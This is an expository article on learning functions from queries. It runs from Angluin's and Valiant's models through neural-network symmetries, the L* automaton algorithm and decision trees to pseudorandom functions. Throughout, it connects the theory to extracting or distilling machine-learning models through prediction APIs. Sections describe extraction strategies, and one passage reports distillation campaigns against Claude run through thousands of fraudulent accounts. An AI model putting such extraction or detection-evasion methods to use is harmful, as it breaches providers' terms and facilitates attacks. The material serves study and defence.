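# What Queries Reveal About a Function, from Learning Theory to Distilling a Model Through an API

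## What it means to learn a function by asking it questions

Learning a function from queries means reconstructing an unknown function by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. A provider runs the secret function, and a client sends inputs and receives outputs but never sees the program that computes them. This is called query access, or black-box access. Computer scientists have studied this as a learning problem since the 1980s, and cryptographers study a closely related problem when they ask whether an attacker who can encrypt messages of their choice can work out the key.

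The problem became commercially important when companies began to sell the predictions of machine-learning models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, described services on which a model's owner could charge others for each prediction; Google's minimum price was $0.50 per thousand queries. Such an owner wants many people to use the model but nobody to copy it. Many makers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are in the same position because they sell answers and keep the weights, the numbers set in training, on their own servers.

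### A secret with three unknowns

Suppose the provider's function takes two numbers and returns f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and b = 5. The client knows the form of the function but not these values. The input (0, 0) returns 5, which is b. The input (1, 0) returns 8, which is w₁ + b, so w₁ = 3. The input (0, 1) returns 3, which is w₂ + b, so w₂ = −2. These three queries determine the function at every input, including those the client never tried.

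Two queries would not have been enough, since any value of w₂ still fits the answers at (0, 0) and (1, 0). Three inputs on one line would also fail. With (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the client could have predicted the last answer, which is always twice the middle one minus the first. With d variables the client needs d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues note that d + 1 random inputs are enough with high probability, even if the service returns a probability computed from w·x + b instead of the number itself. They used this observation to build equation-solving attacks on deployed models.

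The three queries in the example identify f only because f is known to be linear. The function g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 + 7x₁x₂ also returns 5, 8 and 3 at the three chosen inputs, but at (1, 1) it gives 13 where f gives 6. However many queries a client makes, some function matches all the answers and differs from the secret function elsewhere, and only prior knowledge can rule it out. Learning theorists express that knowledge as a function class, the set of functions to which the secret is known to belong, and every result about what queries reveal is relative to such a class. In the example, the class is all linear functions of two variables.

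### Exact and approximate learning

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) set out much of the vocabulary. The learner tries to identify an unknown set. In a membership query, it picks an element and is told whether the set contains it. For functions in general, a membership query is a request for the value at an input the learner chooses. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole hypothesis and receives either a yes or a counterexample. APIs don't answer equivalence queries, but a client can imitate them by comparing its hypothesis with the API's outputs on random inputs. A hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 such tests.

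In exact learning, the learner must end with a program that agrees with the secret function f on every input. Angluin allows the learner a single final guess, which must be right. Approximate learning, which Leslie Valiant formalized in 1984, allows a small error and a small chance of failure. Given a probability distribution D over inputs, an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ, the learner must output a hypothesis h such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, h differs from f on a set of inputs to which D gives probability at most ε. This is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

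Exact learning can take exponentially more queries than PAC learning takes samples. Suppose the secret is a string of n binary digits, and each query asks whether a given string is the secret. An adversary in the provider's place can answer "no" every time, and each "no" rules out only one string, so exact learning takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. For n = 20 that is 1,048,575. A PAC learner instead draws labeled strings from D. If the secret turns up, it outputs the secret; otherwise it outputs any string that has not turned up. Angluin shows that a number of samples growing only linearly in n is enough. With high probability the sample contains every string with probability above ε/2, so if the secret is missing, it and the wrong guess each have probability at most ε/2, and the total error is at most ε. The learner can therefore meet the PAC standard without knowing the secret. Whether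 that is good enough depends on whether the client cares about typical inputs or needs the secret itself.

### Queries and computation are separate budgets

A client can fail to learn a function because it runs out of queries, or because it lacks the computing power to work out the function even when it has all the answers it needs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) measure an attack by both the number of queries and the amount of computation, as cryptographers do with attacks on ciphers. Learning the linear secret takes little of either. Finding the secret string takes many queries but almost no computation, since the client just tries strings one after another.

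Angluin describes a strategy that needs few queries but can need an impossible amount of memory. Suppose the class contains N candidate sets and the learner may propose any set in an equivalence query. The learner keeps a list of all candidates that fit the answers so far, and proposes the set of elements that more than half of them contain. Any counterexample is an element on which the majority was wrong, so it removes at least half of the list, and log₂ N queries are enough to leave one candidate. If every set in the class can be described in 1,000 bits, the learner needs at most 1,000 queries. But the list can start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, too many for any computer to store.

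### Four things a client may want

Clients differ in what they would accept as a copy. Recovering a model's parameters, or building a model that behaves like it, is called model extraction, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sort its goals by strictness in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The linear secret shows the differences if the provider now returns only a label, "yes" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 > 0 and "no" otherwise. Suppose too that the provider's model is slightly wrong, and that the correct label is "yes" when 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 > 0.

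A client may want the parameters themselves, (3, −2, 5), but it cannot recover them from labels because (6, −4, 10) produces the same label at every input. Jagielski and colleagues name this goal exact extraction and call it a strawman for that reason.

Functionally equivalent extraction asks for a copy f̂ with f̂(x) = f(x) for all x, and (6, −4, 10) meets that standard. It is the hardest goal that inputs and outputs alone can support, and for some networks it takes too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with 3k hidden units that, much like the secret string, return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. They show that if each input feature has p possible values, extracting these networks takes on the order of pᵏ queries. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and twelve hidden units (k = 4), that is about four billion queries. They also prove that checking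 whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, even given both sets of weights.

Fidelity is the probability that the copy and the original give the same label on an input drawn from a distribution the client chooses, and the client tries to maximise it. The copy (3, −2, 4.9) differs from the original only where 3x₁ − 2x₂ lies between −5 and −4.9, so its fidelity is nearly perfect if inputs seldom fall in that strip. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct label, whether or not the original does. The copy (3, −2, 4) is more accurate but less faithful than (3, −2, 4.9), because it is right in the strip between −5 and −4, where the provider's model is wrong and a faithful copy would be too.

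*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) connects these goals to motives. Somebody who wants to stop paying for the API needs task accuracy. Somebody who wants to study the model to prepare an attack, such as finding inputs that fool it, needs fidelity, because the copy has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

In practice, it is much easier to match a model's accuracy than to achieve high fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the model. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave a client the pictures from a training set of house-number photographs, without the labels. With 250 queries, the client trained a classifier that was right 95.82% of the time, against 97.36% for the original. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, they trained copies on an original network's answers, and the copies matched it on 93.4% of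 test images. Giving a copy the same starting weights and the same order of training data raised this only to 93.7%, since the graphics processors still introduced small random differences. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was 60.2% without these matched conditions and 65.7% with them. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the distribution of inputs is also given, so Tramèr and colleagues report two error rates, one on inputs like the training data and one on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space.

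A copy can be slightly off when the outputs are decimal numbers rather than labels. Carlini and colleagues call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of S. Suppose the provider of the original linear secret rounds its answers, with an error of up to 0.005 each. The client's three queries then give slightly wrong values of w₁, w₂ and b. For inputs between 0 and 1, the copy is off by at most 0.015, so it is (0.015, 0)-functionally equivalent there. At (100, 100), the error can reach about 2.

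### Different parameters, same function

When the provider returned the full number w·x + b, the client could read off the parameters. The client cannot do this with a neural network, even with unlimited queries and exact answers. The simplest useful kind of network passes its inputs through a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network then adds up the units' outputs using another set of weights.

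The linear secret can be written as such a network. With u = 3x₁ − 2x₂, unit A outputs max(0, u), unit B outputs max(0, −u), and the network returns A − B + 5. Since max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, the result is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 at every input. Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the list of parameters but not the function. The same is true of doubling the weights going into A and halving the weight coming out of it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call these two operations permutation and scaling, and both preserve the function in any fully connected ReLU network. A layer of 128 hidden units has 128! orderings, a number with 216 digits, and a client who sees only outputs cannot tell which one the provider uses.

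In the example, adding any constant c to the sum inside A, subtracting it from the sum inside B, and changing the final 5 to 5 − c also leaves the function unchanged, and neither permutation nor scaling produces this change. Grigsby and colleagues call such extra freedoms hidden symmetries and describe several ways they arise. For example, a unit may never switch on, or two units in consecutive layers may never be on together, so the weight between them has no effect. Their experiments with random networks suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetry falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as input size and width grow together.

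*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the cases where mathematicians have shown that the known symmetries are the only ones. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, permutation and scaling are the only symmetries unless two units switch on along the same boundary, as A and B do.

Language models also have symmetries. In each attention head, the component that decides how much influence earlier words have, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse changes nothing. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), the position encoding in many current models restricts these changes, but rescaling one matrix of a head and inversely rescaling the other still leaves the output the same. Queries can therefore determine a network's parameters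 at best up to its symmetries. This ambiguity is harmless for most clients, because all the remaining possible sets of parameters behave identically.

### How a language-model API differs from the textbook oracle

Theorists model the provider as an oracle that returns the exact value at any input. Carlini and colleagues assume that the client can submit arbitrary vectors of real numbers, knows the network's architecture, and receives complete outputs in 64-bit precision. A language-model API gives a client much less access. Inputs are mostly text, so a client cannot change one by a thousandth and see how the output changes. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but the system draws one token at random, appends it and repeats, and the client sees the resulting text. OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists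 text as the model's only output.

Some APIs have let clients reduce the randomness or see the probabilities, but that access has narrowed. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports being unable to change a GPT-5 model's temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, although one participant still obtained some from GPT-5.1.

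Three queries are enough to learn the secret linear function when the provider returns exact values, but the client needs many more when the provider samples its answers. Suppose the provider returns "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) and "no" otherwise. At (0, 0), where f is 5, about one answer in 149 is "no", and the client must repeat the query about 15,000 times to estimate f with a standard error of 0.1. It needs far fewer queries at inputs where both answers are common, though it must first find them. At (−1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), where f is 0, 1 and −1, about 1,400 queries in total give the same precision at each point.

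At Google's 2016 minimum price, 1,400 of those queries would have cost 70 cents, which hardly matters for a secret this small. But Jagielski and Papernot point out that a client training a copy pays for every label and raises its risk of detection with every query.

Unlike the textbook oracle, a provider can read what clients send and refuse to serve them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without authorisation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which need not look odd for any single customer. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic traced the campaigns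 through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that the prompts differed from ordinary use in volume, structure and focus.

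## Functions that a modest number of queries gives away

A client can learn a linear function with three unknown coefficients in three queries, but it may need more than a million to find a secret string of 20 binary digits. Both secrets have short descriptions, so description length does not explain the difference. The number of queries depends on how much the client can learn from one answer and on whether some query would rule out a large share of the remaining candidates whatever the answer.

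### How much an answer can tell

Suppose the class contains N functions and each answer takes one of r values. A client that makes q queries can see at most r^q different sequences of answers. Its choice of the next query depends only on the answers so far, so it cannot tell apart two functions that produce the same sequence. To identify any of the N functions, it therefore needs r^q ≥ N, or q ≥ log N / log r, which is log₂ N for yes/no answers. Randomness hardly helps, since a client that flips coins and only has to succeed three times out of four still needs log₂ N − 1 queries (Bshouty 2017, *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*).

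Testing pooled blood samples can come close to this bound. In 1943 Robert Dorfman considered how to find the few men with syphilis among a large number of recruits without testing each one. He proposed mixing blood samples and testing the mixture, which is positive if at least one man in the pool is infected. Suppose exactly 10 men out of 100,000 are infected. There are about 2^144.3 possible sets of ten, so no scheme can guarantee an answer in fewer than 145 tests. Repeated halving needs at most 170, because it finds one infected man in at most 17 tests, and the doctors can then remove him and start again.

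The bound is lower when each answer can take more values. Suppose the provider's function is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b again, but the client knows that all three coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Then N is a billion, and a single answer can also take a billion values, so the bound is one query. One query is enough, because the last three digits of f(1,000, 1,000,000) are b, the next three are w₁ and the first three are w₂. This method fails when the coefficients can be any real numbers, which is why the client needed three queries before.

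The counting bound is only a minimum. For a secret string of n bits, it gives n queries, but the client may need as many as 2ⁿ − 1.

### Parities

Parity functions meet the bound exactly. A parity function on n bits has a hidden set of positions and returns 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. There are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the client needs at least n queries. It can find the set with exactly n by setting one bit to 1 at a time. If n = 4 and the hidden set is {1, 3}, the inputs 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 return 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the 1s mark the hidden positions. If the provider may also have flipped every answer, the class doubles in size and the client needs one more query, on the all-zero input.

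Any n linearly independent inputs also work, because each answer is a linear equation modulo 2 in the n unknown bits. A set of n + 10 random inputs contains n linearly independent ones with probability above 99.9%. If the client knows that at most d positions matter, it needs far fewer queries. Bshouty cites algorithms that use on the order of d log n, which matches the counting bound up to a constant.

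### Teaching dimension

Counting the functions in a class doesn't show how hard it is to find a secret string, so learning theorists have looked for a better measure. One candidate is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns defined as the smallest number of labeled examples with which a teacher who knows the function can identify it, for the hardest function in the class. In the worst case, a client needs at least this many membership queries, because its queries and their answers would themselves serve as a set of teaching examples.

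The teaching dimension is n for parities on n bits. For secret strings it is 1, because the teacher knows the string and can show it with the label "yes". So the teaching dimension also fails to explain why the client, who doesn't know the string, needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, fixed this by also considering functions outside the class. A specifying set for any function h, whether or not h is in the class, is a set of inputs such that at most one function in the class agrees with h on all of them. The extended teaching dimension, written k here, is the size of the smallest specifying set for the h that needs the most inputs. For secret strings, suppose h always returns "no". Every candidate agrees with h except at its own string, so a specifying set must include all but one of the strings, and k = 2ⁿ − 1.

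The client needs at least k queries. If the provider answers according to the worst h, then after fewer than k queries at least two functions in the class fit all the answers, and the client cannot know which one is the secret.

There is also an upper bound of k⌈ln N⌉ queries, which Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro prove for a much wider family of query types in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*. Suppose V candidates remain, and let m be the function that returns their majority answer at each input. The definition has to cover functions outside the class because m may be one of them. Some set of at most k inputs specifies m, so at most one candidate agrees with m on all of them. At least V − 1 candidates therefore disagree with m on one or more of these inputs, and on some input at least (V − 1)/k of them do. The client queries that input. If the answer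 matches m, it excludes the candidates that disagree with m there. If it doesn't, it excludes at least half of all the candidates. Either way, the client excludes about one candidate in k, and one is left after k⌈ln N⌉ queries.

For parities on 20 bits, these bounds put the number of queries between 20 and 280, and the true number is 20. Moshkov lowered the upper bound to roughly k log₂ N / log₂ k and found classes that need that many queries, up to a constant factor. So if a class has a small k and a short description, the client can learn it in few queries. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight such measures, including the two described here, for membership queries, equivalence queries or both.

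These results don't make the computation easy. The majority function requires the same unmanageable list of candidates as Angluin's strategy for equivalence queries, and Bshouty reports that finding the best strategy is NP-complete even when the whole class is given as a list. A greedy client, which always picks the query that splits the candidates most evenly, uses at most about ln N times the optimal number of queries, but it also needs the list. The client that learns a parity by setting one bit at a time doesn't need the list because it uses the structure of the class.

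### Learning an automaton

A finite automaton reads a string letter by letter, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Suppose the provider's secret is an automaton that reads strings of the letters a and b and accepts those whose number of a's is divisible by three. It needs three states, one for each remainder, and the letter b leaves the state unchanged. The client knows only that the secret is some finite automaton.

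Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced the algorithm L* for this problem. The client fills in a table using membership queries and occasionally proposes an automaton in an equivalence query. Each row stands for a string, each column for an ending, and each entry is the answer for the string followed by the ending. If two strings have different rows, some ending gives them different answers, so they must take the secret automaton to different states.

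The client starts with the empty string and no added ending. The empty string gets "yes", and of its one-letter extensions, a gets "no" and b gets "yes". No string kept so far has the row "no", so the client has found a new state. It keeps a to represent that state and queries aa and ab, which both get "no". Every extension now has the same row as some string the client has kept, a condition called closed, so the client can draw an automaton with two states. The automaton stays in its accepting start state when it reads b and moves permanently to a rejecting state when it reads a, so it accepts exactly the strings without an a.

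It is wrong, and the equivalence query returns a counterexample, say aaa. The client keeps aaa and all its beginnings, and queries their extensions aab, aaaa and aaab. The table now contains a contradiction. The strings a and aa have the same row, "no", but adding another a to each gives aa, which the provider rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. So a and aa cannot lead to the same state. The client adds a column for the ending a and makes five more queries to complete it:

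| String | Answer for the string | Answer with an extra a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| aaa | yes | no |
| b | yes | no |
| ab | no | no |
| aab | no | yes |
| aaaa | no | no |
| aaab | yes | no |

Three different rows appear, so the new automaton has three states. The row for aaa matches the row for the empty string, so a third a leads back to the start. Appending b to a string never changes its row, so reading b never changes the state. The client proposes this automaton, and the teacher accepts it. The whole process took 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

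L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals when the secret automaton has n states, because the table never has more distinct rows than the automaton has states and every counterexample adds at least one distinct row. With an alphabet of k letters and counterexamples of at most m letters, the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) rows and n columns. This limit is 81 entries for the example and three million for an automaton with 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of at most 100 letters. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that engineers have applied L* in system design and verification.

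### Random tests in place of a teacher

A client of an API has to replace equivalence queries with random tests, and Angluin shows how many are enough. A hypothesis that is wrong with probability at least ε passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ gives q = (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, q is about 300, so a client that finds no mismatch in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the hypothesis's error is below 1%.

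That calculation covers one hypothesis, but L* may test several, and each has its own chance of wrongly passing. Angluin therefore increases the number of tests with each new hypothesis. If the i-th hypothesis may wrongly pass with probability δ/2^i, the total stays below δ, and the client needs (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) tests for that hypothesis. In the example above, that means 369 tests for the first hypothesis and 439 for the second.

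In practice the client often finds a mistake much sooner. The two-state automaton above is wrong on 340 of the 1,024 strings of ten letters, so a client that picks them at random should find a counterexample after about three tests.

Random tests almost always fail when the secret automaton accepts only one string of 20 letters, which is the secret-string problem in another form. The automaton has only 22 states, but the client's first hypothesis will reject every string, and 300 random strings have about a 0.03% chance of including the one it should accept. A real equivalence query would have returned that string as the first counterexample. L* learns automata exactly in few steps only because a teacher supplies such counterexamples, and membership queries alone cannot always replace them.

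For other classes, a good enough approximation from the class is exact. Any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so a parity function that disagrees with the target on fewer than half must be the target. Bshouty states the general rule that if any two functions in a class differ on more than a fraction η of inputs, a client that finds a function in the class with error at most η has found the target.

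### Decision trees

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, uses its value to choose which bit to read next, and returns a value when it reaches a leaf. Its depth is the largest number of bits read on any path. Suppose the provider's function takes 100 bits and returns x₂ if x₁ = 0, and x₃ if x₁ = 1. This is a tree of depth 2 with four leaves, and the other 97 bits don't affect the output. The client knows that the depth is at most 2 but not which bits matter.

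Kushilevitz and Mansour (1993), in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, learn such trees by writing them as sums of parities. Let the output +1 stand for 0 and −1 for 1. For a set S of positions, let χ_S(x) be +1 if x has an even number of ones in S, and −1 otherwise. Every function on n bits is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ functions χ_S. The weight of χ_S, called its Fourier coefficient, is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs, so it measures how well that parity predicts f. The provider's tree is

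f = ½χ_{2} + ½χ_{1,2} + ½χ_{3} − ½χ_{1,3}.

When x₁ = 0, the terms with position 3 cancel and leave x₂, and when x₁ = 1, the terms with position 2 cancel and leave x₃. The other 2¹⁰⁰ − 4 coefficients are all zero. In general, a tree of depth d has at most about 4^d nonzero coefficients, however many input bits there are. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1.

The client estimates one coefficient by querying random inputs and averaging f(x)χ_S(x). The hard part is finding which coefficients to estimate. Kushilevitz and Mansour write each set as a string of n binary digits, with a 1 for every position in the set, and group the sets by how their strings begin. For a beginning α, let F(α) be the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets whose strings begin with α. If F(α) is zero, the client can discard all those sets at once. If not, it extends α by a 0 and by a 1 and estimates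 both sums.

The client can estimate F(α) without knowing any of the coefficients. If α has r digits, the client draws a random ending x of n − r bits and two random beginnings y and z of r bits each, then queries f at yx and zx. It averages f(yx)f(zx)χ_α(y)χ_α(z) over many such draws. For a fixed x, the average of f(yx)χ_α(y) over all y keeps only the parities that begin with α. Because y and z are independent, the expected product for that x is the square of this average, and averaging the square over x gives F(α), the sum of those parities' squared coefficients.

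In the example, the search starts with the beginnings 0 and 1, each with weight ½. The next step has four beginnings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with weight ¼. From then on the client keeps only four beginnings at each step, so it tests eight per step. In total it estimates 790 sums instead of 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Every sum is either 0 or at least ¼, and about 1,500 pairs of queries per sum are enough to tell which, with a 99% chance of making no mistake on any of them. That is about 2.4 million queries in total.

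That is a lot for a function of three bits, and a simpler method needs fewer. The client finds two inputs with different answers, switches half of the bits where they differ from one input's values to the other's, and keeps whichever half still contains a change in the answer. After six or seven such steps it has found a bit that matters. Then it holds that bit fixed and repeats. This usually takes well under a hundred queries, including the eight needed to tabulate the function once the client knows the three bits. Kushilevitz and Mansour's method is more useful when a tree involves many variables, and later algorithms need fewer queries than theirs. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives about 2^(2d) log n queries for a randomized algorithm by Feldman, ignoring smaller factors. It gives 2^(18d) log n for the deterministic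 version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm. Bshouty's earlier survey derived 2^(13d) log n, but even that is far too many queries for a tree of depth 5.

Any algorithm that learns decision trees of depth d needs a number of queries that grows like 2^d in the worst case. Some of these trees return 1 only when d particular bits have particular values, so learning them requires guessing a secret string of length d. Shallow trees take few queries, but a tree of depth 20 may take a million.

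A client can also learn deeper trees if it accepts an approximation and the tree has few leaves. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* give the argument. The absolute values of the coefficients of a tree with s leaves add up to at most s, so at most s²/ε coefficients have absolute value at least ε/s. The squares of the rest add up to at most ε. A client that keeps only the large coefficients and rounds the resulting sum to +1 or −1 is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For 20 leaves and a 5% error, the client keeps at most 8,000 coefficients.

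This guarantee is for uniformly distributed inputs, where every string of n bits is equally likely. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, describe the method as the main tool for learning decision trees under that distribution. Real inputs are rarely uniform. Suppose the provider's tree has a special branch for inputs whose first ten bits are all 1. Only one uniform input in 1,024 reaches it, so an approximate copy can get the whole branch wrong with little effect on its average error. If the client's own inputs all begin with ten ones, the copy may be wrong every time. If the tree is shallow enough for the client to find every coefficient exactly, the sum equals the tree at every input and this problem disappears.

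### Isolating one part at a time

Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, call a query good for a set of candidates if every possible answer rules out at least a certain fraction of them. They prove that a client that knows the length of the secret's description can learn a class in a polynomial number of queries exactly when every set of two or more candidates has a good query, with a fraction that shrinks at most polynomially. A short description limits the number of candidates, and each good query eliminates a fraction of those that remain. In the classes above, the good queries come from inputs that isolate one part of the description: a single bit set to 1 for a parity, an ending that separates two states for an automaton, and inputs that share an ending for a decision tree.

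A small change to a class can remove such inputs. One example is the class of rules that return "yes" when at least u of the bits in a hidden set are 1. The client turns bits on from left to right until the answer becomes "yes". The last bit it turned on must be in the hidden set, and exactly u bits in the set are now on. Turning off any other bit that is on changes the answer only if that bit is in the set. To test a bit that is off, the client turns it on and turns that last bit off, and the answer stays "yes" only if the new bit is in the set. About 2n queries recover the whole rule.

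If bits can also count against the total, each weight can be −1, 0 or 1. The rule x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 2 returns "yes" only for the input 110, and similar rules can single out any string of n bits. Bshouty cites a lower bound for this class on the order of 2ⁿ/√n queries. These rules take hardly any longer to describe than the earlier ones, but when a rule singles out one string, nearly every input returns "no", and the client never finds the threshold from which it could test the bits one by one. ReLU networks do have such thresholds, at the inputs where a hidden unit switches on. Cryptographers, by contrast, build functions with short keys whose answers reveal nothing useful to an efficient client.

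## Functions that queries do not reveal

Suppose the provider's function takes 40-bit inputs and returns a secret value v at one secret input s and zero everywhere else. This is a point function, and the secret string of the earlier sections is the case v = 1. Exact learning therefore takes about 2⁴⁰ queries in the worst case, or roughly 35 years at 1,000 queries a second. If s is equally likely to be any input, a client that sends a billion queries over eleven and a half days has a 0.09% chance of finding it. A client that misses s also learns nothing about v.

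As with the secret string, a client that accepts an approximation does not have to find s. Here it needs no queries, because the function that always returns zero is wrong on only one input in 1.1 trillion. One reason to tolerate some error is that a learner may have to see every possible input to rule out very rare corner cases (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). The all-zero copy is bad only for a client whose inputs often include s, and that client would soon come across v anyway.

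Neural networks can compute functions of this kind, as do the networks for which Jagielski and colleagues proved their lower bound of pᵏ queries. For each of k input features, three ReLU units compute max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − m) + max(0, x − b), where m is the midpoint of a and b. This gives a bump that is zero outside the interval from a to b. When every bump is scaled to a height of 1, the k bumps add up to more than k − 1 only if all of them are positive. A last unit subtracts k − 1 and keeps the positive part, so the network returns zero unless every feature lies in its own interval. Splitting each feature's range into p intervals gives pᵏ boxes that do not overlap. Each box has its own network, and the client again has to try them one by one. The bound holds even for a client with unlimited computing power, but an all-zero copy is again nearly perfect.

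### Functions that look random

Cryptographers can make the client fail at almost every input instead of just one. Suppose the provider tosses a coin for every possible 128-bit input and stores the results. The answers a client has seen are independent of all the others, so it can only guess the answer to a new input. Storing 2¹²⁸ bits is impossible, so a pseudorandom function replaces the table with a short key.

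Pseudorandom functions are defined by a test. A client sends queries of its choice to a box that contains either the keyed function f_s, with a random key s, or a truly random function, and then guesses which one it is. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it guesses "pseudorandom" in the two cases. A family of functions is pseudorandom if anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly, and if every client whose running time grows at most polynomially with the key length has an advantage that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in that length.

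Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such a family from any pseudorandom generator. A generator G turns a random string of k bits into 2k bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. Let G₀(s) be the left half of its output on s and G₁(s) the right half. To compute f_s at the input 101, the provider applies G₁ to the key, G₀ to the result, and G₁ to the result of that:

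f_s(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(s))).

The construction is a binary tree with the key at the root. The two children of each node are the two halves of G's output on that node, and an input describes a path from the root to a leaf. A tree for 128-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but the provider computes only the nodes on the input's path, which takes one call to G per input bit. *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (2026) describes a variant that needs only slightly more than log k calls. For a yes/no function, the provider can return just one of the leaf's k bits.

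The security proof replaces the tree's labels with random strings one level at a time. For inputs of n bits, it compares n + 1 hypothetical providers, numbered 0 to n. Provider i gives the nodes on level i random labels, choosing each label when a query first reaches the node, and computes everything below with G. Provider 0 runs the real function, and provider n runs a truly random one. If a client can tell these two apart with advantage ε, it can tell some provider i from provider i + 1 with advantage at least ε/n. Those two differ only in whether the labels on level i + 1 are outputs of G or fresh random strings. The client's q queries reach at most q nodes on level i, and replacing G's output at one node after another divides the advantage by at most q. The client could therefore be used to tell a single output of G from random bits with advantage at least ε/(nq). With n = 128 and about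 a million queries, nq is 2²⁷, so if no efficient algorithm has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against G, no efficient client has one above 2⁻⁵³ against the tree. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) gives a version of this proof for trees of any depth, verified by the proof-checking program Lean.

All of this depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* explains that if they do, pseudorandom functions exist too. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most of cryptography relies on them.

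### Why no efficient client can learn them

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, trace the link between pseudorandom functions and learning back to Valiant's 1984 paper. For the proof, suppose a learner sends q queries to a pseudorandom function with d-bit inputs and one-bit answers, then outputs a program h that predicts the answer at a random input with probability ½ + γ. A client can pass the test described above by running this learner on the box, querying a random input x, and guessing "pseudorandom" if h(x) matches the answer.

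If the box contains the pseudorandom function, h's prediction matches the box's answer at x with probability ½ + γ. If it contains a truly random function, the answer is a random bit that h cannot predict unless the learner already queried x, which happens with probability at most q/2ᵈ. The two then match with probability at most ½ + q/2ᵈ⁺¹. For d = 128 and a trillion queries, the extra term is about 2⁻⁸⁹, so the client's advantage is almost exactly γ. A learner that was right 51% of the time would give the client an advantage of about 1%, which no efficient client can have. So an efficient learner cannot do noticeably better than guessing.

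The argument does not restrict the form of h, so a client may use a decision tree, a neural network or any other program that runs in reasonable time. Servedio contrasts such representation-independent results with weaker ones that apply only to learners whose hypotheses have a particular form.

The obstacle here is computation, whereas for the point function it was the number of queries. With a 128-bit key, each one-bit answer should rule out about half of the remaining keys, so after 140 answers the chance that any wrong key still fits them all is about 0.02%. The client then has enough information to identify the function at every input. But if it has to try the keys one by one, the search would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second.

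*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) shows a partial converse for typical classes of circuits. If such a class is hard to learn, it contains pseudorandom functions. The result covers only exponential levels of security, and the construction is non-uniform, so it may need a different program for each input length.

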